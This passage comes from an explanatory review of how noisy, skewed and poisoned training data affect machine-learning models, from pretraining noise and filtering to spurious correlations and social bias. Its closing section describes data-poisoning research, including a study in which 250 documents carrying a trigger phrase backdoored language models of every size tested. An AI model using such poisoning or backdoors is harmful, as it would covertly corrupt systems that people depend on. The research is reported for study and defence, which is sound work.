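With α = 0.2, p_c = 0.055 and p_n close to 1/50,000, sacrificing performance on clean text to fit the noise lowers the overall loss only if k is below about 690. No model can predict random tokens better than chance, so this sacrifice gains almost nothing and k tends to be large. The noise therefore hardly changes which model has the lowest loss.

The proof assumes that noise and clean text never share a context, so a model can always tell them apart. Text in two different languages nearly meets this condition, and Ru and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why one model can learn both English and French from mixed text. However, the proof is only about the lowest loss a model could reach, not whether training reaches it.

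The paper also warns that noise may harm later tasks even when the loss barely changes, but the evidence is thin. Simple linear classifiers trained on the models' outputs averaged 71.2% accuracy over four tasks for the model pretrained without noise and 71.3% for the one pretrained with 20% random noise. Accuracy fell to 69.8% only for a model pretrained with 5% of a different noise, concentrated on a narrow range of tokens. That drop disappeared when the classifier was a small neural network.

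### When noise makes training fail

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied training runs in which the loss rises and does not recover. They trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters on part of the pretraining text for Meta's Llama 4, mixed random tokens into every document, and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its lowest value so far for at least 600 consecutive steps. Without noise, no run diverged at any model size.

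The type of noise strongly affected how often training diverged. In a model with 540 million parameters and 55% noise, training diverged more often as the set of noise tokens shrank from the full vocabulary of 200,000 to five. The choice of those five tokens hardly mattered. Inserting noise between the existing tokens caused more divergence than overwriting them.

Zhang and colleagues then studied the effect of model size using the most harmful combination, five tokens inserted at random positions. Training diverged more often with more noise and with larger models, and depth had a far greater effect than width. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) at 5% noise, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%.

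Ru and colleagues reported no divergence, but they drew their noise from the whole vocabulary and kept it separate from the text, and their main model had only 12 layers. They also trained only one model at each noise level, and a failure that affects 15% of runs has an 85% chance of not appearing in a single run.

Even when training succeeds, noise scattered through every document raises the loss more than noise confined to separate documents. If 5% of the tokens in every document are insertions at random positions, the model has to reserve 5% of its probability for noise at every step. This adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to the loss on each ordinary token. The same share of noise in separate documents of 1,000 tokens would add at most a thousandth of that. This explains the higher loss, but not why training diverges or why a smaller set of noise tokens makes divergence more likely. One possibility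 is that a model can learn to expect five recurring tokens but can learn almost nothing from noise drawn from the full vocabulary.

The failures also depended on the models' design. A transformer's attention layers compute a score for each pair of tokens and convert the scores into weights. If the scores grow too large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and training becomes unstable. In the noise experiments, training diverged in settings where the largest score exceeded about 1,800 at step 1,000. When too high a learning rate caused the divergence, the threshold was about 4,000, so the scores can help developers diagnose a failed run.

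None of the main experiments used QK-layernorm, which rescales the vectors from which attention computes its scores. When Zhang and colleagues added it to the 540-million-parameter model, no runs diverged, even at 70% noise, where all 20 had failed without it. Cleaning the data still gave the lowest loss.

The measured rates also may not carry over to other training runs. The team used the same peak learning rate in every run, transferring it between model sizes with a method designed mainly for changes in width. Some of the effect of depth may therefore come from a learning rate less suited to deep models. They also stopped each run after 20,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, of a schedule meant for 15 trillion, so their figures omit any later failures. The experiments show that scattered, repetitive noise can destabilise a transformer without this safeguard, but the 15% figure is not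 a forecast for an ordinary web collection with 5% junk.

### Filtering with unlimited computation

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, questioned whether large models need filtered web text. The title refers to an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that simple methods that use more computation eventually overtake methods built on human judgement. For the paper, the researchers drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions.

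| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop word | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents with few repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of the above and similar tests | 13% | 87 million |
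| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb without duplicates, after selection by a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The researchers trained separate models for many combinations of dataset, model size and training length, repeating the data as often as necessary. They measured each model's average loss on three collections that are cleaner than the raw archive: C4, a set of educational web pages, and a set of synthetic texts.

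The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most filtered versions of the sample than with the unfiltered one. Only DCLM-Baseline was no better than the unfiltered sample after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample, and the other filtered versions showed no sign of losing their lead. Models with 330 million or more parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point earlier. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the unfiltered sample had the lowest loss, 3.37.

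A likely reason is that a large model soon learns most of what a small dataset can teach it, so more passes bring little benefit. The discarded pages still contain something to learn. The strictest filter left so little text that it was almost certain to give worse results, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

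They next added two kinds of junk to the sample. One was strings of made-up words, each with three to eight random letters. The other was additional web documents with their words in random order, up to eight times the size of the original sample. Both raised the smallest model's loss but did less harm to larger models. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with shuffled documents overtook the model trained on the plain sample after about 11 billion training tokens, except the one given the most shuffled text.

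Shuffled documents still contain some useful information. A shuffled page about France, for example, still has "France" and "Paris" near each other, and the pages were new to the model. The experiment therefore shows that a large model can learn from badly damaged extra text. The benefit disappeared for the first token of each document, where the model has no context to indicate whether the document is shuffled.

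Mohri and colleagues explain the role of model size with a linear model that predicts an output vector from an input vector. Its rank, r, limits how many independent patterns it can represent. The data come from several tasks, such as ordinary text and junk, each with its own pattern and with inputs that do not overlap. The lowest achievable error, apart from unavoidable noise, is

σ²_{r+1} + σ²_{r+2} + …,

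where the σ values measure the strength of the patterns in descending order, and more common tasks have stronger patterns. Suppose 80% of the data are junk, 20% are text, and the two patterns are otherwise equally strong and lead to unrelated outputs. A model of rank 1 then learns the junk and ignores the text. A model of rank 2 learns both, and the junk costs nothing. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfectly recognisable junk, so it does not say how large a real model has to be.

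Larger datasets also require more training before unfiltered data gives better results than RefinedWeb. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through a sample of 2 billion tokens, and ten through one of 10 billion. A model with 80 million parameters eventually did better with unfiltered data on the smallest sample but not on the largest.

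The team used crossing points like these, from models with up to 7 billion parameters, to extrapolate to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens. They fitted one trend assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and another assuming four passes through the data. In both, the unfiltered collection overtakes RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP (arithmetic operations).

The two trends agree on total compute but imply very different models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so at 10³⁰ FLOP, 600 tokens per parameter means about 17 trillion parameters and 42 passes through the data, whereas four passes means about 170 trillion parameters. The projection also extends 24,000-fold beyond the largest sample tested and relies on some crossing points that are themselves extrapolated, so it is only a rough indication that the crossing is far off.

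### Filtering on a fixed budget

The experiments with unfiltered data are designed to find the lowest loss a dataset allows, however much compute that takes. A developer usually needs the lowest loss for a given compute budget, which can call for a different dataset. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 1/2,000 of the compute at their projected crossing. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would still be only a tenth of the compute at the crossing.

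The results favour filtering when little computation is used. Across all the runs on the 670-million-token sample, the unfiltered dataset was the worst of the six at low levels of computation and became the best only at high levels. The researchers expect filtering to remain important wherever computation is the bottleneck.

The reason is that low-quality text displaces better text, an effect visible in the measurements by Guo and colleagues. DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens when built from the full archive. A developer with enough compute to train on 1 trillion tokens could use it without repeating a document. If the developer drew 1 trillion tokens from the unfiltered archive instead, the filter would keep only about 20 billion of them. Even if the rest did no damage, it would have to be nearly as useful as the selected text to be worth the training time.

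Other studies have similar findings. Mohri and colleagues cite work by Alex Fang and colleagues in which repeating high-quality text beat using a larger, loosely filtered collection at low budgets. They also cite Sachin Goyal and colleagues, who found that the best filter for models of images and text becomes less strict as the budget grows. Limited model capacity also matters. Ru and colleagues cite experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in which low-quality data reduced how much knowledge a model could store, sometimes by a factor of 20.

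Developers can also keep all the text but give good text more weight or save it for the end of training. Mohri and colleagues tested neither option, so even at budgets where an unfiltered collection works better than a filtered one, a well-weighted collection might work better still.

### Data quality in scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality to the best-known one, the Chinchilla law:

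loss = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Q measures data quality and equals 1 for clean data. In the simplest version, Q is the share of uncorrupted tokens, so a corpus with 10% corrupted tokens has a Q of 0.9. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments.

The formula assumes that noise reduces the effective number of examples, as symmetric label noise does by the factor (1 − 2ρ)². Subramanyam and colleagues approximate that factor by Q², but the approximation is poor. At ρ = 0.2, the exact factor is 0.36 while Q² is 0.64, and Q⁴, at 0.41, would be closer. Developers therefore need to measure γ for their own kind of data. In experiments on translation and language modelling, with three dataset sizes and seven quality levels, the team found that loss changed predictably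 with quality and that moderate corruption did limited harm. The effective amount of data fell less than proportionally with Q, so a corpus with 20% corruption would be worth more than 80% of a clean one of the same size.

The formula puts model size and data quality in separate terms, so for any two datasets it predicts that the same one will be better for models of every size. It therefore cannot describe the reversal in the filtering experiments, where the smallest model did better with filtered data and the larger ones with unfiltered data. A single value of Q also treats 5% noise as equally harmful whether it is in separate documents or scattered through every document. The formula may still be useful for comparing different amounts of one kind of noise.

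### Synthetic training before noisy text

Guo and colleagues tried to make the model more tolerant of low-quality text instead of cleaning the data. Before pretraining, they briefly trained it on artificial sequences generated by 1,000 small recurrent networks with random weights. These sequences look like noise, but each token depends on the ones before it. After training on 65 million of these synthetic tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters needed up to 49% fewer pretraining tokens to reach the same final loss as a model that skipped this step.

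The gain depended on the structure of the sequences, as artificial sequences that copied only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples brought almost no gain. Tests of attention suggest how the method works. During ordinary training on noisy data, models increasingly used noise tokens to predict other noise tokens, and this happened less after the synthetic stage. The difference emerged only during pretraining. At the start of pretraining, attention among noise tokens was stronger in models that had gone through the synthetic stage.

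Some of the gain is a head start that the model also gets on clean data. In the 160-million-parameter model, the synthetic stage had reduced the loss by 0.024 on clean data and by 0.057 at 50% noise after 10,000 steps. After 20,000 steps, the reductions were 0.021 and 0.031, so the extra benefit under noise had shrunk from 0.033 to 0.010. The 1-billion-parameter runs covered only about 1.6 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, whereas developers often train on hundreds per parameter. Guo and colleagues have not shown that the saving would persist over training of that length.

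### Plausible falsehoods

A false statement in good prose gives a model no stylistic clue that it is false. Mohri and colleagues use the example "The capital of France is Copenhagen". The context is the same as in the true sentence and only the next token differs, so this is label noise in the ordinary sense. A model trained on enough such sentences should learn the wrong capital.

They analyse the problem with a simple model of prediction, in which the probability of an answer is its share among similar training examples, weighted by how similar they are. Let P be the correct answer's share. Let r be the proportion of wrong examples that pass a filter divided by the proportion of correct ones that pass. Filtering then reduces the loss on the correct answer by

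−ln(P + (1 − P)r).

If P is 60% and wrong examples pass the filter half as often as correct ones, r is 0.5 and the correct answer's share rises to 75%. A filter that judges only style passes true and false statements at the same rate, so r is 1 and the share stays at 60%. If the filter removes accurate but untidy pages more often than polished false ones, r exceeds 1 and filtering makes the prediction worse. In this account, a larger model has the same problem because it learns to reproduce the shares in its data.

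To estimate how common such falsehoods are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They used GPT5-mini, an OpenAI language model, to classify whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. The table gives the average number of documents.

| Subject | Supporting the answer | Contradicting it |
|---|---|---|
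| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Of the documents that either supported or contradicted the correct answer, at most about 8% contradicted it, too few to change the majority answer if spread evenly across the questions. However, the study was brief and covered subjects with rare keywords, which make searching easy, but popular misconceptions about such subjects may also be rare. It reports no human check of the judgements. The averages could also hide questions for which most relevant documents are wrong.

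Mohri and colleagues' warning about added falsehoods rests on theory, since they did not train a model on them. The closest experimental evidence is that larger models more readily learned Scaria and colleagues' counterfactual answers, but those answers followed a single rule, whereas false statements on the web mostly concern separate facts. When few documents mention a fact, a handful of false ones could outnumber the true ones, whether they are honest mistakes or deliberate poisoning.

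## Skewed data: rare classes, small groups and misleading correlations

A model can learn a bad rule from skewed data even if every label is correct, and the remedies differ from those for label noise. Early stopping, for example, protects networks against scattered wrong labels but can seriously harm performance on small groups.

### Rare classes

Logistic regression expresses the log-odds of class 1, ln(η/(1 − η)), as a weighted sum of the features plus an intercept. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds are the sum of two terms. The first depends on how much more common the case's features are in class 1 than in class 0. The second is the log of the ratio of class 1's size to class 0's, which is 0 when half the examples are positive and ln(1/99), or −4.6, when 1% are. If the model is well specified, meaning the true log-odds are a weighted sum of the features plus an intercept, training at 1% positives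 instead of 50% lowers the intercept by 4.6 and leaves the weights unchanged.

The ranking of cases stays the same, but a case that scores 95% after balanced training scores only 16%. A developer who knows how common the class will be in use can correct the intercept afterwards. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) proves a matching result for developers who discard most of the common class to save computation. With enough data, only the intercept is biased, and adding the logarithm of the fraction of the common class kept corrects it.

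The correction does not make up for having few positive examples. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) shows that the precision of the estimates depends on the number of positives, not the size of the dataset. With 100 positives, going from 10,000 negatives to a million therefore helps little. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) explains that in small samples, logistic regression can also underestimate the probability of a rare outcome, and cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 positives per feature.

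Support vector machines do not estimate log-odds that could be corrected. Where a share η of cases is positive, the expected hinge loss of a score f is η × max(0, 1 − f) + (1 − η) × max(0, 1 + f). This loss is lowest at f = −1 whenever η is below 0.5. A flexible machine with enough data therefore gives the same score to a patient with a 40% risk and one with a 0.1% risk, and changing the threshold later cannot separate them.

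The imbalance has to be corrected during training, usually by penalizing errors on the rare class more heavily. *Modeling The Stable Operating Envelope For Partially Stable Combustion Engines* (2013) multiplies that penalty by the ratio of the class sizes and a tuning factor. A multiplier of 99 moves the boundary from η = 0.5 to η = 0.01. *Flexible High-dimensional Classification Machines and Their Asymptotic Properties* (Qiao, 2013) nevertheless describes support vector machines as resistant to imbalance. That holds when the classes barely overlap, because the boundary then depends only on the examples nearest to it, so extra negatives far away have no effect.

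In a decision tree, a leaf with 30% positives predicts negative even if positives make up only 1% of the data. Using the leaf's share of positives instead of its majority class avoids this, but the shares are harder to correct than an intercept. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) applied the standard correction to random forests trained on undersampled data. The resulting prevalence estimates varied with the sampling rate and the number of features considered at each split. The paper recommends learning the correction from data.

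Resampling may not be worthwhile when the goal is an accurate risk estimate. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which models trained on the original class mix were calibrated at least as well as those trained on resampled data.

Giving underrepresented examples more weight, the usual remedy for skewed data, can lose its effect in neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weighting affects a network early in training, but the effect fades if the network can fit all its training examples. Once the network classifies every example correctly, further training mostly widens the gap between the classes, and the widest possible gap does not depend on the example weights. Penalizing the size of the network's parameters restored some of the effect.

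*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares model classes while reducing the share of borrowers in the data who default. The table gives the average AUC on six datasets.

| Model | 15% defaults | 0.25% defaults | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained transformer) | 0.783 | 0.718 | 0.065 |
| TabICLv2 (pretrained transformer) | 0.778 | 0.715 | 0.063 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.770 | 0.683 | 0.087 |
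| Logistic regression | 0.716 | 0.689 | 0.027 |

The pretrained models have the highest AUC at both rates, but logistic regression's AUC falls the least. This is probably because having few defaults to learn from does more harm to models that fit more complicated patterns. A shifted intercept does not explain the losses, since AUC does not depend on the threshold.

This ranking of models does not hold everywhere. *An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (2025) used emergency and intensive care records and found that XGBoost was often among the strongest models, while the rank of the pretrained models varied by task. The study used macro F1, which depends on the classification threshold as well as on how the model ranks cases.

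### Rare words and rare objects

Imbalance is extreme in language modelling, where each possible next token is a class and most words are rare. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that under plain gradient descent, the loss falls more slowly on rare words than on common ones, because each step follows the average gradient and a rare word contributes little to it. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, reduces the problem by dividing each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. The same effect appeared in image networks and linear models, so it does not depend on the transformer.

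Photographs on the web are just as uneven. In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, which trains a network to match images with their captions. They found that a model's accuracy on each class was less closely correlated with the number of training images of that class for CLIP than for ordinary classifiers.

Much of the difference came from the training task. An ordinary classifier compares every image with all 1,000 classes, whereas CLIP compares it only with the captions in the same batch. A batch of 1,024 captioned images contained only about 600 of the classes, so when CLIP trains on an image of a rare object, many of the common classes are absent and cannot bias the prediction. Wen and colleagues confirmed this by making an ordinary classifier choose from a random subset of classes at each step, which made it about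 as robust as CLIP trained on simple template captions. More descriptive captions and more data helped CLIP further. The web data did not help by itself, because at equal size its extreme imbalance made models more biased towards common classes.

### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study misleading correlations. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, mostly matching the type of bird. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups:

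| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

The rule "water in the picture means waterbird" is right for 95% of these images and wrong for every image in the two small groups. A model that followed this rule and ignored the bird would score 95% on test images with the same mix. Waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the data, so raising accuracy on them from 60% to 90% would add about a third of a percentage point to average accuracy.

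Relying on a misleading feature can even raise average accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for a regression model that it can lower the loss on test data from the same source as the training data. The feature is informative in such data, and the harm appears only when the mix of examples changes or the exceptions are evaluated separately. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy.

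Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds test images.

| Training | Ordinary, average / worst group | Group DRO, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits every example | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| With a strong weight penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
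| Stopped early | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |

Under ordinary training, early stopping lowers worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7%. The network learns the background early because many examples share it, and fits the correctly labelled waterbirds on land late, as it would mislabelled images. With Group DRO, limiting how closely the network fits the training data improves worst-group accuracy. Group DRO reduces the loss of the worst-performing group, so it has little effect once the network fits every example and the loss in every group is close to zero.

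### When a larger network does worse

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied model size while giving each group equal total weight in training. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair, which is rare among the men. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while the largest ones fitted every training image and had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they used logistic regression on random combinations of features from a pretrained network. Worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 combinations and at least 42.4% once the model could fit all the training data. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

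A small model that relies on the misleading feature cannot fit the heavily weighted exceptions, so it has to use the real feature. A large model can fit them with either feature because it can memorise individual examples. Training again tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data, and each memorised example makes the weights larger. The model therefore relies on whichever feature leaves fewer examples to memorise.

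The paper's simulation has 3,000 examples, of which 300 contradict the misleading feature. Its noise settings imply that the real feature, used alone, points to the wrong class for about 16% of examples, or 476. Relying on the misleading feature therefore requires less memorisation, because the model has to memorise only the 300 exceptions. If the groups were equal in size, it would have to memorise 1,500. This count ignores examples that the model classifies correctly by a narrow margin, but it can be used to predict when the effect should reverse.

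In the simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were balanced, or when the misleading feature was noisy enough compared with the real one. The accompanying theorem covers an extreme case, where exceptions to the misleading correlation make up at most one example in 2,001. In that case, a large enough linear model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small one can stay below a quarter.

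Discarding data also reverses the effect. When Sagawa and colleagues cut every CelebA group to the size of the smallest, a large network had a worst-group error of 15.1%, although it trained on only 3.4% of the images. Weighting had failed because it doesn't change how many examples the network must memorise, whereas discarding majority examples reduces the number it must memorise if it uses the real feature.

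The warning about size applies mainly to weighted training. Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group results at every size when they trained without weights. Pham, Chan and colleagues also trained many networks without weights for *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), and found that greater size did no harm. It consistently helped pretrained networks on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, but did not help networks trained from scratch. Pham and colleagues recommend a larger pretrained model when each example's group is unknown, and Group DRO when it is known.

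### What pretraining adds

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the source of this advantage in language tasks. In MultiNLI, models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it usually does when the two share many words. The HANS test contains pairs that break this pattern. For example, "The manager saw the tourists" does not follow from "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists".

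A BERT model trained from scratch scored 49.9% on HANS, no better than chance. The pretrained version scored 62.5%, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 77.1%. But the training set already contained 727 pairs like those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues removed the counterexamples with the most shared words, up to 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop. Pretraining had made the models better at learning from a few counterexamples, but they still needed some.

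Models need more exceptions to learn from when the exceptions are more complicated. On PAWS, a test of question pairs that share all their words but differ in meaning, pretrained models scored between 36% and 43%, about the same as a model trained from scratch (41%), even though the training set contained 247 similar pairs. These sentences were longer and more complex than those in HANS. Longer fine-tuning also helped. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on the exceptions kept rising until about the tenth, and most of that gain came after ordinary accuracy had levelled off.

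A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds images in which background and bird always matched. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on birds against plain grey. The network's features contained the information needed to recognise the bird, but the last layer gave the background too much weight. They therefore retrained only the last layer, using a small set with groups of equal size, and kept the rest of the network fixed.

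| Task | Misleading feature | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Average accuracy falls in every row, so a developer who chose models by their average would reject the retrained version each time.

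Retraining the last layer requires examples with known groups, and it works only if the network has already learned the useful features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that on Waterbirds these features come largely from pretraining, and it advises against using that dataset as the main test of what a network learns. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images that paired a simple digit with a harder photograph. When the two always indicated the same class, the networks did not learn the photograph well enough for a new last layer to recover it. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that on medical data, retraining can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to misleading features.

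### Large models in 2025 and 2026

Much larger models still rely on such correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images and found that they scored 31 to 50 percentage points lower on images made to contain a misleading cue than on images without one. The benchmark deliberately collects misleading cases, so the gap does not show how often models fail in everyday use. Changing the prompt did not help. Fine-tuning on a varied set of misleading images improved accuracy on kinds of misleading images the model had not seen, but somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

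Post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining, can introduce new correlations. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. All three had learned accidental patterns from that data, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but size made no large difference.

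*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one instruction-following task, raising the share of misleading examples in DPO training from 10% to 90% lowered accuracy by 1.6 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 3.2 for one with 8 billion and 4.2 for one with 70 billion. The differences between the models are too small to establish a trend with size, but there is no sign here that larger models are immune.

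*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) found that accuracy on factual question answering also fell as correlations in the training text, such as those between surnames and regions, grew stronger. This happened at every model size tested. The models gave the resulting wrong answers confidently, and methods for detecting false answers often missed them.

### Social bias and model size

Stereotypes in text work in much the same way. If 80% of the sentences about unnamed engineers use "he", the prediction with the lowest loss gives "he" a probability of 80%. These sentences may all be accurate, unlike the labels in biased noise. A larger model can estimate the 80% more precisely, but nothing in the pretraining loss moves it towards 50%. It should also be better at using a sentence that identifies the engineer as a woman, so size can reduce some biased errors and leave others in place.

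Many studies use BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people from different social groups. In the ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the correct response is that it is unknown. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025), which adapts the test to Spanish and Catalan, found that bias generally rose with model size. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (2026) found no simple relationship between size and bias in three families of fairly small models, although accuracy rose with size. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* also warns that a low bias score in a small model does not show that the model is free of bias. A model with poor reading comprehension that answers at random will also get a low bias score.

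Post-training changes how often a model declines to answer, which changes its bias score. Suppose a model gives the stereotyped answer to 30% of ambiguous questions and the opposite answer to 10%, a difference of 20 points, and declines the rest. If post-training makes it decline 92% of the time and it splits the remaining answers as before, the shares become 6% and 2%, and the difference falls to 4 points. Users see far fewer biased answers, which is an improvement, but when the model does answer, it still favours the stereotype by three to one. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* found that lower rates of biased answers often came with more abstention, and also tested models under forced choice.

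Other measures also give mixed results. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), larger models showed stronger bias for or against politicians, countries and companies. Instruction-tuned models showed less bias than base models (0.346 against 0.432), but the difference was small compared with the variation between cases.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that the correlation between bias and parameter count varied with the test format. It covered three social categories on five datasets. In the comparative format, 9 of the 15 correlations were significant, all of them positive, while only one was significant in the isolated format. The models came from different families and generations, so even the significant correlations do not isolate the effect of size.

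Within a single model family, bias can rise or fall with size. *Edu-MMBias* (2026), which tests educational decisions made by models that accept images, found that bias fell steadily with size in the LLaVA family. In Qwen3-VL, it rose up to 8 billion parameters and was lower again at 32 billion. The form of the input made a larger difference than size. Racial bias in the models' decisions was close to zero (0.009) with text alone, but 0.187 with images. Post-training may have suppressed the bias mainly for written descriptions, in which case a text-only audit would have missed it.

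## Small numbers of targeted examples

Random errors do limited harm because they push a model in different directions and largely cancel. In any one direction, the combined push of n random errors typically grows with √n, whereas that of n examples pushing in the same direction grows with n. If every example pushes equally hard, 250 that push in the same direction have about the same effect as 62,500 random ones. We can therefore learn little from a noise sweep with random flips about poisoning, the deliberate insertion of training examples chosen to change a model's behaviour. Honest mistakes and one-sided sources also add up in this way when they happen to push in the same direction.

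### How far one example can move a boundary

The weight vector of a trained linear support vector machine is a sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label and by a coefficient between 0 and a limit C, which is higher when the weight penalty is weaker. One example can therefore add at most C times the length of its feature vector to the weight vector. C does not limit this length, so a single example with extreme feature values can have a very large effect. With a radial kernel, the similarity between two cases never exceeds 1 and decreases with distance, so an example directly adds at most C to any score and almost nothing to the scores of distant cases.

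*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) measured how much a single deliberately designed training example can increase classification error. They trained linear support vector machines on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. The machines misclassified 2% to 5% of new images when one ordinary mislabelled image was added to the training set, and 15% to 20% when the added image was specially designed. Each added image had a wrong label and made up about 1% of the training set, so the proportion of wrong labels cannot explain the difference.

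Biggio and colleagues added a point to the training data of a support vector machine in an artificial problem with two features. With a linear kernel, the loss on held-out data kept rising as the point moved away from the other examples, so they had to limit its position. With a radial kernel, the loss peaked at a moderate distance. This matches the difference in how much each kernel lets one example contribute.

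The digit results come from individual runs chosen as illustrations. The error also grew steadily with the share of designed images when averaged over repeated runs, but it varied a lot between runs because the training sets were so small. The attacker in these experiments also knew the whole training set, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. The attacker chose the label of the added image too, which they point out would not be possible against a spam filter whose users label the messages.

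### The same 250 documents in models of every size

One example in 100 is a large share for language models, whose training data run to billions of tokens. Researchers who had experimented with poisoning pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, which is an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the percentage matters.

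The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, studied backdoors, which change a model's behaviour only when a trigger phrase appears in its input. In the main experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table shows what share of the training data 250 poisoned documents (about 420,000 tokens) make up at each model size.

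| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, and its effect was similarly strong. The effect was measured as the increase in perplexity after the trigger; perplexity rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 indicates clearly degraded text, and every model poisoned with 250 or 500 documents ended with an increase above 200. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work.

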